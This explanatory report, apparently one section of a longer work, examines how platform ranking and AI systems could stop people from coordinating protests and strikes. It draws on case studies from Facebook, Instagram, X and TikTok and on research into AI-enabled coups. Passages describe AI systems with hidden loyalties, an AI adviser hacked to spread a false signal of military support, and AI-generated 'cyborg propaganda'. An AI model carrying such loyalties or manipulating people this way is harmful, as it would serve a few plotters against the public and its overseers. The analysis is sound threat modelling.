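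Facebook staff came to see an entire movement as something to limit. In April 2021, BuzzFeed News published an internal Facebook report about "Stop the Steal", the campaign that falsely claimed Donald Trump had won the 2020 presidential election. The first large group opened on election night and had more than 300,000 members when Facebook removed it two days later, but others replaced it. Because staff judged each group separately, they could remove one only after it had broken enough rules on its own. The top 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. On 6 January 2021, supporters of the campaign stormed the US Capitol.

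After the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Facebook staff began to treat such groups as connected networks. When some Trump supporters tried to launch a "Patriot Party", Facebook hampered its growth by restricting its promoters, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in October 2021. The company also extended its pre-election halt on recommending political groups to users. In September 2021, it announced a policy against networks that cause "coordinated social harm" and removed accounts, pages and groups linked to Querdenken, a German movement against pandemic restrictions, though it didn't ban all Querdenken content.

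Facebook said it wanted to prevent violence, and after 6 January it had good reason to fear more. But the same measures would work against a peaceful movement, and Facebook alone decided which networks counted as harmful.

It is unclear whether Facebook's measures worked. The Patriot Party came to nothing, but Trump announced in February 2021 that he wouldn't start a new party, which may have been enough to end it. In Germany, protests against pandemic rules grew the following winter, with many people organising on Telegram. The measures may have slowed recruitment on Facebook, but they did not stop people from gathering.

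Meta's wider limits on political content affected every movement at once. In 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported internal results from the tests Facebook had begun in 2021. When Facebook sharply reduced recommendations of political posts, views of established news outlets fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Donations through Facebook's fundraising tool also fell. Donating isn't a coordination problem, but the drop is one of the few signs that such a limit reduced what people did as well as what they saw.

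In February 2024 Meta announced that, unless users changed a setting, Instagram would stop recommending political posts from accounts they didn't follow. According to Fortune (2024), the campaign group Accountable Tech found that the reach of five prominent progressive accounts, with 13.5 million followers between them, fell by 65% on average over about three months. Meta replied that there could be other causes. Five accounts are a small sample, and all of them were well known before the change. A new group that few people knew about would probably have lost more.

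Even so, protests over the war in Gaza spread to more than a hundred US university campuses that April and May, weeks after the limit took effect. Students already knew one another and could see tents on the lawn, so they may have needed Instagram less than strangers would. The protests might also have been larger without the limit.

Meta reversed the policy in January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office. According to *Tell Meta*, a petition by the campaign group Free Press, Trump said the same day that his threats against the company had "probably" influenced its changes. Meta said it was responding to users who wanted to see more political content again. Whatever the motive, one company changed the political reach of millions of people twice in less than a year.

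### India's Cockroach Janta Party

The most serious recent allegations of hidden suppression concern the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a youth movement that began as a satirical Instagram page in May 2026 and later demanded that India's education minister resign over leaked exam papers. The Reuters Institute describes it as less coordinated than youth movements elsewhere in South Asia that organised on Discord and Telegram. Participants mostly posted their videos on Instagram, so the CJP probably depended more on a ranked feed than those movements did.

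Some of the restrictions were visible. In May, X withheld the party's account, reportedly on government orders, and the party's founder, Abhijeet Dipke, complained of hacked Instagram accounts (Business Today, 2026). On 22 July, two days after the party marched on Parliament, Instagram briefly withheld the party's account in India, with a notice citing a legal request.

Around the same time, creators began to complain of a less visible problem. *As cops target ‘offensive’ posts, Jantar Mantar reportage and reels are disappearing* (Rout, 2026) quotes reports of a "sudden and unexplained collapse in reach" that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, passed on. Users also found protest videos marked as "sensitive content", sometimes with a viewing button that didn't work. Officials acknowledged receiving requests to take down some protest content, but none aimed at the movement's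 senior figures, according to *Meta ‘mistakenly’ blocked CJP spokesperson's WhatsApp account amid content-blocking allegations* (The Economic Times, 2026). Meta did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC.in), a legal group, wrote in its *Statement on Reports of Shadow Banning* that the reasons behind the reports "remain unclear", and SFLC.in (2026) later asked Meta to explain how it treats accounts that suddenly lose reach.

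The most detailed public figures come from the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026), which compared the Delhi protest with a student protest in Ranchi, the capital of Jharkhand state.

| | Delhi protest | Ranchi protest |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram posts found by keyword | 5,239 | 1,062 |
| Accounts posting | 3,100 | 290 |
| People reached | 18 million | 600,000 |
| Peak views per reel (short video) | 300,000 | 280,000 |
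| Peak share of reels by the top 100 accounts | About 33% | 3% |

Average views per reel about the Delhi protest rose between the day of the march and the education minister's resignation, a period that includes the days when creators reported a collapse in views. This is evidence against a general downranking of the protest, although a few very popular videos can raise the average even if particular creators lose many views.

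Amit Malviya, a politician in the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), made the opposite accusation, that Meta had boosted the Delhi protest and suppressed the one in Ranchi. Delhi did get five times as many posts as Ranchi, and they reached thirty times as many people. But most of the biggest accounts ignored Ranchi, and a reel about it at first drew almost as many views as one about Delhi later did at its peak. These figures can't show whether interest in Ranchi faded on its own or the ranking system turned a small drop in interest into a large one.

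The restrictions in July didn't stop the movement. Index on Censorship (2026), a magazine on free expression, reported that an internet shutdown and alleged shadow bans weren't deterring supporters and might even be encouraging people to turn out. The sit-in lasted 36 days. According to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, the government conceded several demands, including the minister's resignation. Nobody measured how many more people might have come if every post had circulated normally.

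Government pressure on Meta is better documented. When Meta mistakenly removed a video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi from Facebook, a parliamentary committee threatened to end the company's legal protection from liability for users' posts, and a senior executive reportedly flew in to apologise. In August the government announced that platforms would have three hours to remove unlawful content, instead of 36. Such pressure gave Meta a strong motive to restrict too much, but it doesn't show that anyone ordered the company to downrank the protests.

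Most of the restrictions that followed were blocks, which hide a post or account from everyone in India. Journalist Yaqut Ali posted an interview with a former CJP spokesperson three times. Instagram blocked the first copy within minutes and the last, which had no hashtags, after seven or eight hours. The notice cited India's Information Technology Act. Some blocks were harder for their targets to notice. Shrishti Khanna, who had about 100,000 followers, told Alt News that she received no notification when Instagram blocked her account in India on 7 July. Followers told her they couldn't find her account, and she discovered the reason by searching through her settings.

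SFLC.in counted 268 restricted posts and 83 restricted accounts in the first 29 days of October, during protests over changes to the electoral rolls (Mehrotra, 2026, *Shrinking reach, silent bans*). Instagram accounted for 174 of the posts, compared with 51 across Instagram, Facebook and X in all of July. The restricted posts included calls to protest. These counts cover only cases that SFLC.in knows about, so better reporting could explain part of the increase. At a press conference in November, Dipke alleged that more than five million posts had disappeared (The New Indian Express, 2026, *‘Only Modi promoted, over 5 million posts removed’*).

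By then the movement had lost much of its force. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributes this to Modi's decision not to crush the protests. That is hard to reconcile with the police violence and blocked posts, but the minister's resignation had also removed the movement's most obvious target. Anyone who blames hidden downranking for the decline would need to rule out that simpler explanation.

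### TikTok after the sale

A new joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. The software company Oracle was among its main investors, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Within days, users complained that videos critical of immigration raids were stuck under review or showing no views. TikTok blamed a power failure at a US data centre. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether the company was suppressing criticism of Trump.

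The timing made people suspicious, but a failure that stops new videos from loading would affect videos about the raids most, because the raids were the most discussed subject that week. Similar faults had occurred before the sale. In 2020, TikTok apologised when the Black Lives Matter hashtag appeared to have no views, and called it a display error. We can't tell from the complaints whether fewer people protested in either case.

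### Ninety minutes on 17 October

The case of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against Trump, began when Instagram visibly took down its account on 17 October 2026, during the coalition's national day of action to encourage early voting before the congressional elections. Instagram suspended the account at about 1:30 p.m. in New York. The page reappeared about 90 minutes later, but the organisers could not log in until after 5:30 p.m.

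Meta apologised and called the suspension an error, but changed its explanation. Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, and that an automated security system had wrongly flagged the activity as a bot's. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) notes that he did not say who was operating the tool.

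Five Democratic senators asked Meta whether it had discussed the protests with the Trump administration, but IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026) notes that their letter doesn't establish that the administration directed the suspension. Fourteen state attorneys general also demanded an explanation, according to IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech*. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised the company for not catching the error sooner.

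Critics had a precedent for suspecting political pressure. A year earlier, Meta had removed a Facebook page that tracked immigration officers in Chicago after the Justice Department asked it to. Associated Press' *Meta bends to federal pressure, deletes ICE surveillance watchdog page* (2025) describes that removal, which was also visible.

A hidden restriction may have accompanied the suspension. In an open letter, the No Kings Coalition (2026) asked why the hashtag #NoKings had stopped filling with posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of that afternoon, and whether Instagram had limited the reach of other accounts' posts about the protests. Stone's explanation covered only the account. Tech.co's *Instagram Insists That Hiding Liberal Terms Was ‘Technical Issue’* reports that Instagram hid search results for "Democrats" in January 2025, which Meta also called an error. Hashtag pages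 do break by accident, but this keeps people from finding one another as effectively as a deliberate limit does.

The coalition counted millions of participants at nearly 3,000 events. That total can't show whether the suspension kept anyone away. Many events in the eastern states were already under way, but it was only 10:30 a.m. in California, where some people may still have been looking for an event to attend. Comparing turnout in the west with organisers' forecasts might reveal an effect, though a small one would be hard to separate from the effects of weather or overoptimistic forecasting.

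Like Instagram's Chinese users in 2014, the organisers looked for another route. That night, No Kings (2026) urged supporters to follow it on platforms that Meta doesn't own.

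## How could an outsider tell suppression from chance?

A drop in one person's reach is very weak evidence of suppression, because drops are common and have many causes. Suppose that on an ordinary day 5% of accounts see their reach halve. Of 1,000 people organising a protest, about 50 will see such a drop each day without any suppression. If these drops occur at random, about 300 organisers will have had at least one within a week. Now suppose the platform is hiding ten of the organisers. About 60 people will have reason to suspect suppression on a given day, and about one in six of them will be right.

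Checking every organiser's reach is more informative than collecting complaints. Chance alone would rarely halve the reach of more than about 65 organisers on the same day, so 150 would need another explanation. But a fault, a spam filter that reacts to many people posting the same link, or fading public interest could also affect many organisers at once. An outsider who sees only her own feed can't distinguish these causes from suppression, which is why the disputed 2026 cases in India and the United States are so hard to settle.

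Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, cite a representative US survey of how people decide that a platform has shadow-banned them. The most common way was noticing a drop in likes and other responses (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%). Other people never notice a shadow ban. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that Facebook users became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one and told them so, but their behaviour didn't measurably change when Facebook only filtered a comment from view. Complaints can therefore undercount suppression as well as overcount it.

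### Comparing posts with similar posts

One way to tell is to compare a post's reach with that of similar posts. *#TulsaFlop* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2020) did this for a prank against Donald Trump's re-election campaign. In June 2020, TikTok users urged one another to register for tickets to his rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stay away. The campaign reported more than a million ticket requests, but fewer than 6,200 people came to the 19,000-seat arena. Many people credited the prank.

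The researchers collected 619 videos promoting it, plus up to 500 recent videos from each of the same users, about 80,000 videos in all. Comparing videos from the same user removes differences in fame. The median Tulsa video had 292 plays, compared with 155 for the other videos, and 76% of users got more plays for their Tulsa video than for their own median video. After the researchers adjusted for likes, comments, shares, followers and video length, the difference shrank to less than 1% and was not statistically significant. They concluded that the Tulsa videos got more plays because viewers responded to them more, and that TikTok hadn't systematically boosted them.

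This adjustment could also hide suppression. Only people who have seen a video can like it, so a video that TikTok shows to half as many people will get roughly half as many likes. Comparing it with videos that have the same number of likes would then show nothing unusual. The researchers had to leave videos with no plays or no responses out of this calculation, and those are the ones a platform would have hidden most thoroughly.

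More data can make a false sign of suppression look more convincing. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the view counts of 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. When they treated each hourly reading as separate evidence, pro-Palestinian videos seemed to get fewer views per follower than pro-Israeli ones, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead.

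A video's view count is nearly the same from one hour to the next, so a hundred hourly readings add little information beyond the first, and all the videos on this topic came from 25 accounts. To test the hourly method, Ibrahim and Girmay repeatedly assigned accounts to the two sides at random, which removes any real difference between them. The hourly method still found a significant gap 95% of the time, compared with 4% when they compared accounts. The pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic and were larger, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower.

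However, so few accounts can rule out only a large difference. The study might have missed TikTok favouring one side so much that a random account from that side beat a random account from the other almost three times in four. It would also have missed a limit that affected both sides equally, as Meta's limits on political content were meant to.

Comparisons are better at finding a blunt rule that affects huge numbers of posts. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, divided views by followers for posts on X about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. The ratios spanned nine orders of magnitude, so a single post's ratio means little. But in the Ukraine discussion, the median ratio was about eight times lower for posts that linked to other websites than for posts without links, and in the election discussion it was four times lower. The researchers found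 no sign that X systematically penalised either political camp.

The researchers couldn't see X's ranking system, so they can't prove that it caused the gap between posts with and without links. The gap could also be because posts that only pass on a headline interest fewer people. If X does penalise links, that would hurt organisers even if X treated every cause alike, because a call to protest often links to a map or a sign-up form.

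### Test accounts and donated feeds

Researchers can study what a platform shows people by opening their own accounts and using software to scroll through the feeds and record what appears. Platforms try to stop this because spammers use the same techniques. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned five of the test accounts towards the end of the study and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the test. A test account can help show whether a stranger interested in labour disputes would ever come across a strike call, but it has no colleagues, so it can't show whether Rosa sees what her colleagues post.

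Real users can download their own histories and give them to researchers. In a 2024 study, Savvas Zannettou and colleagues obtained 9.2 million video recommendations from 347 TikTok users this way. These records show what real people saw, but not what the software evaluated and left out, and the donors are volunteers who may not be typical users. Donors scattered across a country also provide little evidence about any one group.

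### Do restricted accounts cluster?

In 2018, Twitter denied shadow-banning people and blamed some apparent cases on bugs. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested this explanation. If bugs affected users at random, restricted accounts should be scattered evenly across the network.

In April 2020, the researchers checked more than 2.5 million profiles to see whether Twitter left them out of search suggestions or search results, or replaced their tweets with a notice that they were unavailable. They started from randomly chosen users, followed their replies and retweets, and found that 2.34% of the accounts they reached were restricted in at least one of these ways. Around members of the French parliament, the figure was 0.50%. The contacts of restricted accounts were about four times as likely to be restricted as the average account, and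 in one circle of 703 accounts, 45% were restricted.

This clustering can make restrictions much more likely to prevent collective action. If Twitter restricted 2.34% of users at random, the chance that three or more of the ten warehouse workers were restricted would be about 0.1%. In a circle where 45% of accounts are restricted, the chance would be about 90%, and the other workers might never find the eight people they need.

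The result makes random bugs a very unlikely explanation but doesn't show a motive. Spammers mostly interact with other spammers, so an ordinary spam filter could produce the same pattern. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a later study that repeatedly tested about 25,000 US accounts and found that such restrictions were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots. An account that Twitter only downranked, placing it lower in people's feeds, would pass all three checks, so Le Merrer and colleagues warn that their figures may be too low.

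### Reading the code

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, which should in principle make outside comparisons unnecessary. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision in the finished feed back to the software and data behind it, and at 13 points they reached something X hadn't published, such as a model, a list or a setting. The 30 weights that set how much each kind of response counts towards a post's score were all zero in the published code, and X kept the real ones private.

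The researchers also found 36 settings in the code left over from older software that the feed no longer used, and a less careful reader could have accused X of applying rules it had already dropped. Outsiders can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes, either.

X published more code in January 2026, again without the weights. In *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it a "redacted" version that didn't really allow an audit. The next release, on 13 August, was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot.

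X still withheld the instructions it gives to the language models that classify posts. *Demoted, but not labelled*, by the blogger onyxdigital, examines the part of the code that looks for coordinated spam among replies. This code requires at least two suspicious replies in a thread, but the main instructions for judging them are missing. An outsider therefore can't tell whether several workers who replied to their employer with the same strike notice would count as spammers.

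### Auditing links instead of posts

Most of these methods count how many people see a post or check whether an account is hidden, so they can miss the kind of harm in Chwe's model, which depends on who sees whom. Suppose five strikers are enough to close the warehouse, and each of the ten workers' posts reaches exactly four colleagues. If the app sorts the workers into two groups of five who all see one another's posts, both groups strike in Chwe's model. If it arranges them in a ring, where each worker sees the posts of the two nearest people on either side, no more than three workers all see one another's posts, and nobody strikes. An audit of reach would show four readers per post in both cases.

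A link-level audit would instead record, for each pair of people in a group, how much of each person's posting the platform shows to the other. Ten workers have 90 of these links, counting each direction separately. The auditor would then check which links run both ways and whether people who see the same post also see one another's posts. She could also check whether the app suggests colleagues to each other as often as it suggests other people with as many mutual contacts.

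Each pair's posts on other subjects would provide a baseline. If Rosa sees half of what Ana posts about football and almost none of what she posts about pay, a low estimate by the software of how well they know each other can't explain the difference. But Rosa may seldom respond to posts about pay, so the audit would show that the link was weak, not that anyone meant to weaken it. Ibrahim and Girmay's warning about hourly readings would apply here too. Links within one workplace affect one another, so an auditor would need to compare many workplaces instead of treating 90 links as 90 separate pieces of evidence.

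Links between users sometimes fail without anyone intending it. In July 2026, Nikita Bier of X announced that data missing from the algorithm had made users' mutual followers appear less often in their replies, as quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. A user's total number of replies might still have looked normal, because strangers' replies filled the space.

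The platform has the records needed for a link-level audit, since its software logs what it shows to whom. Without the platform's help, researchers would have to persuade whole workplaces or student groups to donate their feeds. Researchers who ran experiments with platforms have had access to such records, but they mostly studied scattered individuals.

### What the law and X now offer

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some rights to this information. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

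| Article | What the platform must do | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give users reasons when it restricts the visibility of their posts, including by demoting them | Posts that rank low only because the software predicts few responses |
| 27 | Explain in plain language the main factors in its ranking | How those factors affected a particular post |
| 38 (very large platforms) | Offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user | People the user has never come across |
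| 40 (very large platforms) | Give approved researchers non-public data for studying risks to society | Anything nobody asks to study |

Article 17 covers restrictions that a platform imposes because it considers a post illegal or against its rules. It doesn't require a notice when the software never introduces two people, since neither has posted anything that the platform restricted. Article 38 lets Rosa compare the two feeds and see which posts by people she follows the ranked one leaves out, but the comparison doesn't show what her colleagues see.

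Article 40 is the most promising for a link-level audit. The risks it covers include harm to civic discourse and fundamental rights, so a study of whether a platform keeps protesters apart should qualify. Researchers have been able to apply under its detailed rules since October 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including one over researchers' access to data. In January 2026, the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to cover how the company manages the risks of its recommender system, and that investigation was still open in August. None of these rights helped the organisers in India or the United States, where the Act doesn't apply.

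In August, X also began testing "Under the Hood", a tool that lets users check for restrictions. Social Media Today reports that X first offered it to a random group of accounts at least a year old. Users can download a file listing the labels X attached to their account and posts in the previous month, provided they posted at least ten times. Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) describes one such file. X had labelled two of the user's 383 posts in July as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to people who didn't follow the account. The file didn't identify the two posts. *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in September X began including restrictions based on local laws in the tool's report.

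This is more than users could learn before, but a clean report doesn't rule out that X has reduced someone's reach. In the code for replies, onyxdigital found that X can give a reply the lowest possible score without labelling it if the author is a government account or has a high reputation score. That exception would rarely affect an ordinary organiser, and the code doesn't show how often it applies. More commonly, a post can rank low without any label because the software predicts that few people will respond.

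The report also arrives late. X produced the file for July on 8 August, so a worker whose call for a 9 July strike had been labelled as spam would have found out a month after the strike was due.

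## What changes when AI systems do the choosing?

Rulers need officials to run the administration, soldiers and police to enforce decisions, and workers to produce the wealth they tax. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, a ruler has to back down or lose power, even in a country without free elections or independent courts. Mass refusal is therefore a check on the misuse of power, but it requires coordination. An officer who disobeys alone faces a court martial, but probably wouldn't if most of the army disobeyed too.

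AI could weaken the check that collective refusal provides by making it harder for people to find out who else would refuse. It could also replace the people whose refusal matters.

### How ten soldiers can take a country

Coups depend heavily on what soldiers expect of one another. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters win by convincing the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded. Capturing a radio station helps because everyone hears the same announcement. Another common tactic is to gather the senior commanders and declare that they all support the coup. When nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it.

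Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can win this way even if two-thirds of the soldiers back the old government, as long as those soldiers don't know how many they are. Asking around to find out would be dangerous. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both coups succeeded, so they don't show how often such small groups fail.

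The regime-change game gives a similar result. Suppose a loyal officer loses nine times as much from failed resistance as she gains from successful resistance, and officers have only private estimates of the new rulers' strength. The new rulers then survive unless about 10% of the army is enough to remove them. If removing them takes 30%, they stay in power even if 90% of the army wants them gone.

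Plotters who keep loyal officers apart also need a false public signal, because each officer would otherwise go on assuming that the old government was in charge. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it to tell everyone at once that the army broadly supports the coup.

### When refusal stops mattering

Forethought's main worry is that people plotting a coup may no longer need to persuade anyone to help them. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later buys. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves. Davidson adds that 10% of an automated army would be enough if it obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

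Strikes and civil disobedience could also fail because AI could do the strikers' work. Davidson contrasts this with a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unwilling to cooperate with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator whose wholly loyal force of drones and robots puts down uprisings.

Automation can weaken refusal long before it replaces everyone. The warehouse closes if eight of its ten workers strike, so the owner needs three people to keep it open. The table shows what happens as machines reduce that number, assuming Rosa thinks each of her nine colleagues is 90% likely to be willing to strike.

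| Workers needed to stay open | Strikers needed to close it | Chance that enough colleagues are willing | Links to cut to prevent a strike in Chwe's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 95% | 3 of 45 |
| 2 | 9 | 77% | 2 of 45 |
| 1 | 10 | 39% | 1 of 45 |
| 0 | No number is enough | None | None |

If Rosa needs to be 75% sure of success, she stays at work once a single person can run the warehouse, even though her colleagues are as willing as before. Hiding workers from one another also becomes easier as fewer are needed, until none are needed and the owner has no reason to hide anyone.

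*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this check could fade without anyone planning it. Governments have had to treat citizens tolerably because they depend on citizens' taxes, labour and military service. States funded by oil depend on their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, its government would be in a similar position.

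Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make resistance harder to organise. States could gain so much influence over culture and behaviour that people would struggle to coordinate, and security services might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. They argue that losses of human influence reinforce one another, in response to the objection that people might notice these changes and organise against them. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.

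*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. Mass refusal could interrupt that progress, so the argument assumes part of what it is meant to show.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) observes that AI increases what a state can do but makes its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that supply them. A few suppliers could then refuse to cooperate, though they would be easier to pressure than millions of citizens.

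AI systems might also refuse orders. Forethought doesn't expect them to be slavishly loyal by default, and predicts pressure to make them follow the law. If a model reliably refused illegal orders, all its copies would refuse at once, without having to guess what the others would do. But *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that developers may struggle to specify when an AI system should disobey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of weapons could leave room for human disobedience.

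Some of this argument rests on evidence. Small forces have taken over countries, and experiments support the idea that people coordinate better when they have common knowledge. The claims that AI will replace most soldiers and officials, and that states will be able to stop unrest before it starts, are forecasts, but AI systems already help choose what people see.

### Ranking posts by what they mean

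X already uses AI to help choose what people see. X says that a model based on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now predicts engagement to order posts in its main feed. According to the online guide dicemanorama, another part of X's software uses Grok to read new posts, sort them by topic and flag spam and safety violations.

Older filters often looked for particular words or hashtags, which people could avoid. When the Indian journalist Yaqut Ali reposted a blocked interview without hashtags, it stayed up for hours instead of minutes. Software that classifies posts by meaning could detect a strike call however its author phrased it.

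An AI ranking system could also penalise a strike call without anyone intending it. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's thread about the code X released in early December 2026, reports that Grok now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's notes, its ranking gives such posts no credit for the replies it predicts. "Reply if you're in, and pass this on" is an ordinary way to organise a walkout, and it pushes people to reply and share.

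Suppose the software estimates a 30% chance that Rosa will reply to such a post from Ana and a 50% chance that she will like it. In Mick's reading, a reply between people who follow each other is worth 20 points and a like about 0.7, so the two predictions add about 6.4 points to the post's score. With the label, they add only 0.35. Mick believes X is already applying this penalty but couldn't confirm it because one switch isn't in the public code.

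The code also contains two measures that X had not switched on. One would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it got more than seven reposts for every 100 likes. An urgent call to action could easily exceed that ratio because people pass it on. The other would show only one copy of an image that several accounts had posted. If all nine of Rosa's colleagues posted the same strike poster, she would see it once and might think only one of them supported the strike.

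These look like measures against spam and repetition, and Mick reports no rule about protest. But when a language model applies a rule, outsiders can't predict its judgments from the code alone. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted for a similar reason that publishing the code would clarify Grok's role.

### Predicting who would go first

Platforms routinely predict who will like a post, but it is much less clear that anyone can predict who will start a protest. The closest documented system belongs to the Chinese company GoLaxy. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites two independent reviews of the company's leaked documents, which describe software that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of political targets and writes propaganda. The documents cover campaigns against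 Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. They show an effort to profile and persuade people, which is easier than predicting an uprising.

Forecasts are unreliable partly because very few people start protests. Suppose an app has a million users in a city, and 1,000 of them would help start a walkout. A model that finds 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 10,890 users, of whom only about one in twelve would help start the walkout.

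Police would cause an outcry if they arrested everyone flagged by an unreliable prediction, but a platform that downranked the same people would inconvenience only about 1% of its users, most of whom would never know. Unreliable prediction therefore protects people much better against arrest than against reduced reach.

Predicting when people will act is harder still. In Granovetter's model, a tiny change in people's thresholds decided whether a riot died out or drew in nearly everyone. Nobody can measure a real population's thresholds that precisely, especially when people hide their views, as many in Eastern Europe did before 1989. But an operator who hid likely organisers all the time wouldn't need to know when they would act.

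More accurate profiles might add little to what a platform can already do by choosing who sees each post. In the picket-line model, a platform that misjudges one worker in five still achieves about 60% of the reduction that a perfectly informed one could.

### Fewer people who might object

Much of what the public knows about hidden limits comes from leaks, including TikTok's "visible to self" label and Facebook's measures against the Patriot Party. Forethought points out that officials can refuse or expose orders they consider illegitimate, and that loyal AI systems would remove this obstacle for those giving the orders.

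Suppose each employee who knows about a secret rule has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. If 200 moderators have to apply the rule, the chance of a leak within a year is about 87%. If AI applies it and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

Platforms already use AI to apply rules, but its effect on leaks is still a guess. Replacing moderators with AI might not make a rule much less likely to leak, because the rule would then exist as a written instruction that one engineer could copy. Automated enforcement also makes mistakes that draw attention. According to Meta, an automated security system suspended the No Kings Coalition on the day of its protests.

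### Assistants that read on people's behalf

Personal AI agents have spread quickly. In October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than ten million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* reports that Dots can browse the web, send e-mail and buy things without being asked.

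Kulveit and colleagues expect people to experience culture increasingly through AI systems that select, interpret and personalise it. This could affect coordination even if every summary were accurate. When workers read the same union web page, each can assume that the others saw what she saw. If each worker's assistant summarises only the parts of the page that seem relevant to her, she does not know what the others were told.

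If each assistant independently has a 70% chance of mentioning a strike notice, the strike does not happen, just as it did not when each worker had a 70% chance of reading the notice by the gate.

But if all ten workers use one assistant that treats everyone alike, and they know this, then anyone who hears about the notice can be certain that the others have too. One popular assistant could provide the public signal that personalised feeds lack. Its owner could also leave the notice out of everybody's summary at once. These effects follow from the theory of common knowledge, but the popularity of Muse and Dots doesn't show that they are happening.

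### Faking agreement and indifference

AI can also change what people think others want by adding voices instead of hiding them. Kunst and colleagues describe a method they call "cyborg propaganda". A campaign's app sends an instruction to thousands of supporters, AI writes each supporter a different message in their own style, and the supporters post the messages from their own accounts. Readers see many real people who seem to have reached the same opinion separately. Earlier campaigns were often exposed because they repeated the same text.

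Campaigns already use such tools. LogiVote, an app that writes unique comments for supporters to post, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues don't measure whether these messages change what people do.

Experiments on coordination suggest that fake indifference could be a powerful way to suppress collective action. In the online experiment by Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues, most people stayed out once programs posing as group members announced that they would stay out. In the voting game by Stewart and colleagues, partisan bots made deadlock far more common. Both experiments involved small groups and small payments, and the programs in the first did stay out, as announced.

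People might hold back even if there were no fake accounts, because they suspected some. Imagine ten delivery drivers who have never met. Like Rosa, each needs seven others to join her and will act only if she is at least 75% sure that they will. All nine of a driver's colleagues post that they will stop work on Thursday. If she thinks each post has a 10% chance of being fake, she is 95% sure that at least seven are real. If she thinks the chance is 20%, she is only 74% sure, and she goes to work. The warehouse workers could ask one another over lunch, so fakes are a greater threat to groups that exist only online.

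### What works in the other direction

The same tools also help people who want to organise. Kunst and colleagues consider the view that AI-assisted campaigns are a way of "unionizing influence", because political and economic elites already benefit most from how platforms rank posts. A union branch with no press officer can now use them to write leaflets, answer members' questions and keep track of pledges at little cost.

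Translation could matter even more in workplaces where people don't share a language. Suppose four of the ten warehouse workers speak only Polish, three only Spanish and three only English. No language group has the eight people a strike needs, however freely its members talk. If all ten can read one another's messages in translation, they can organize one.

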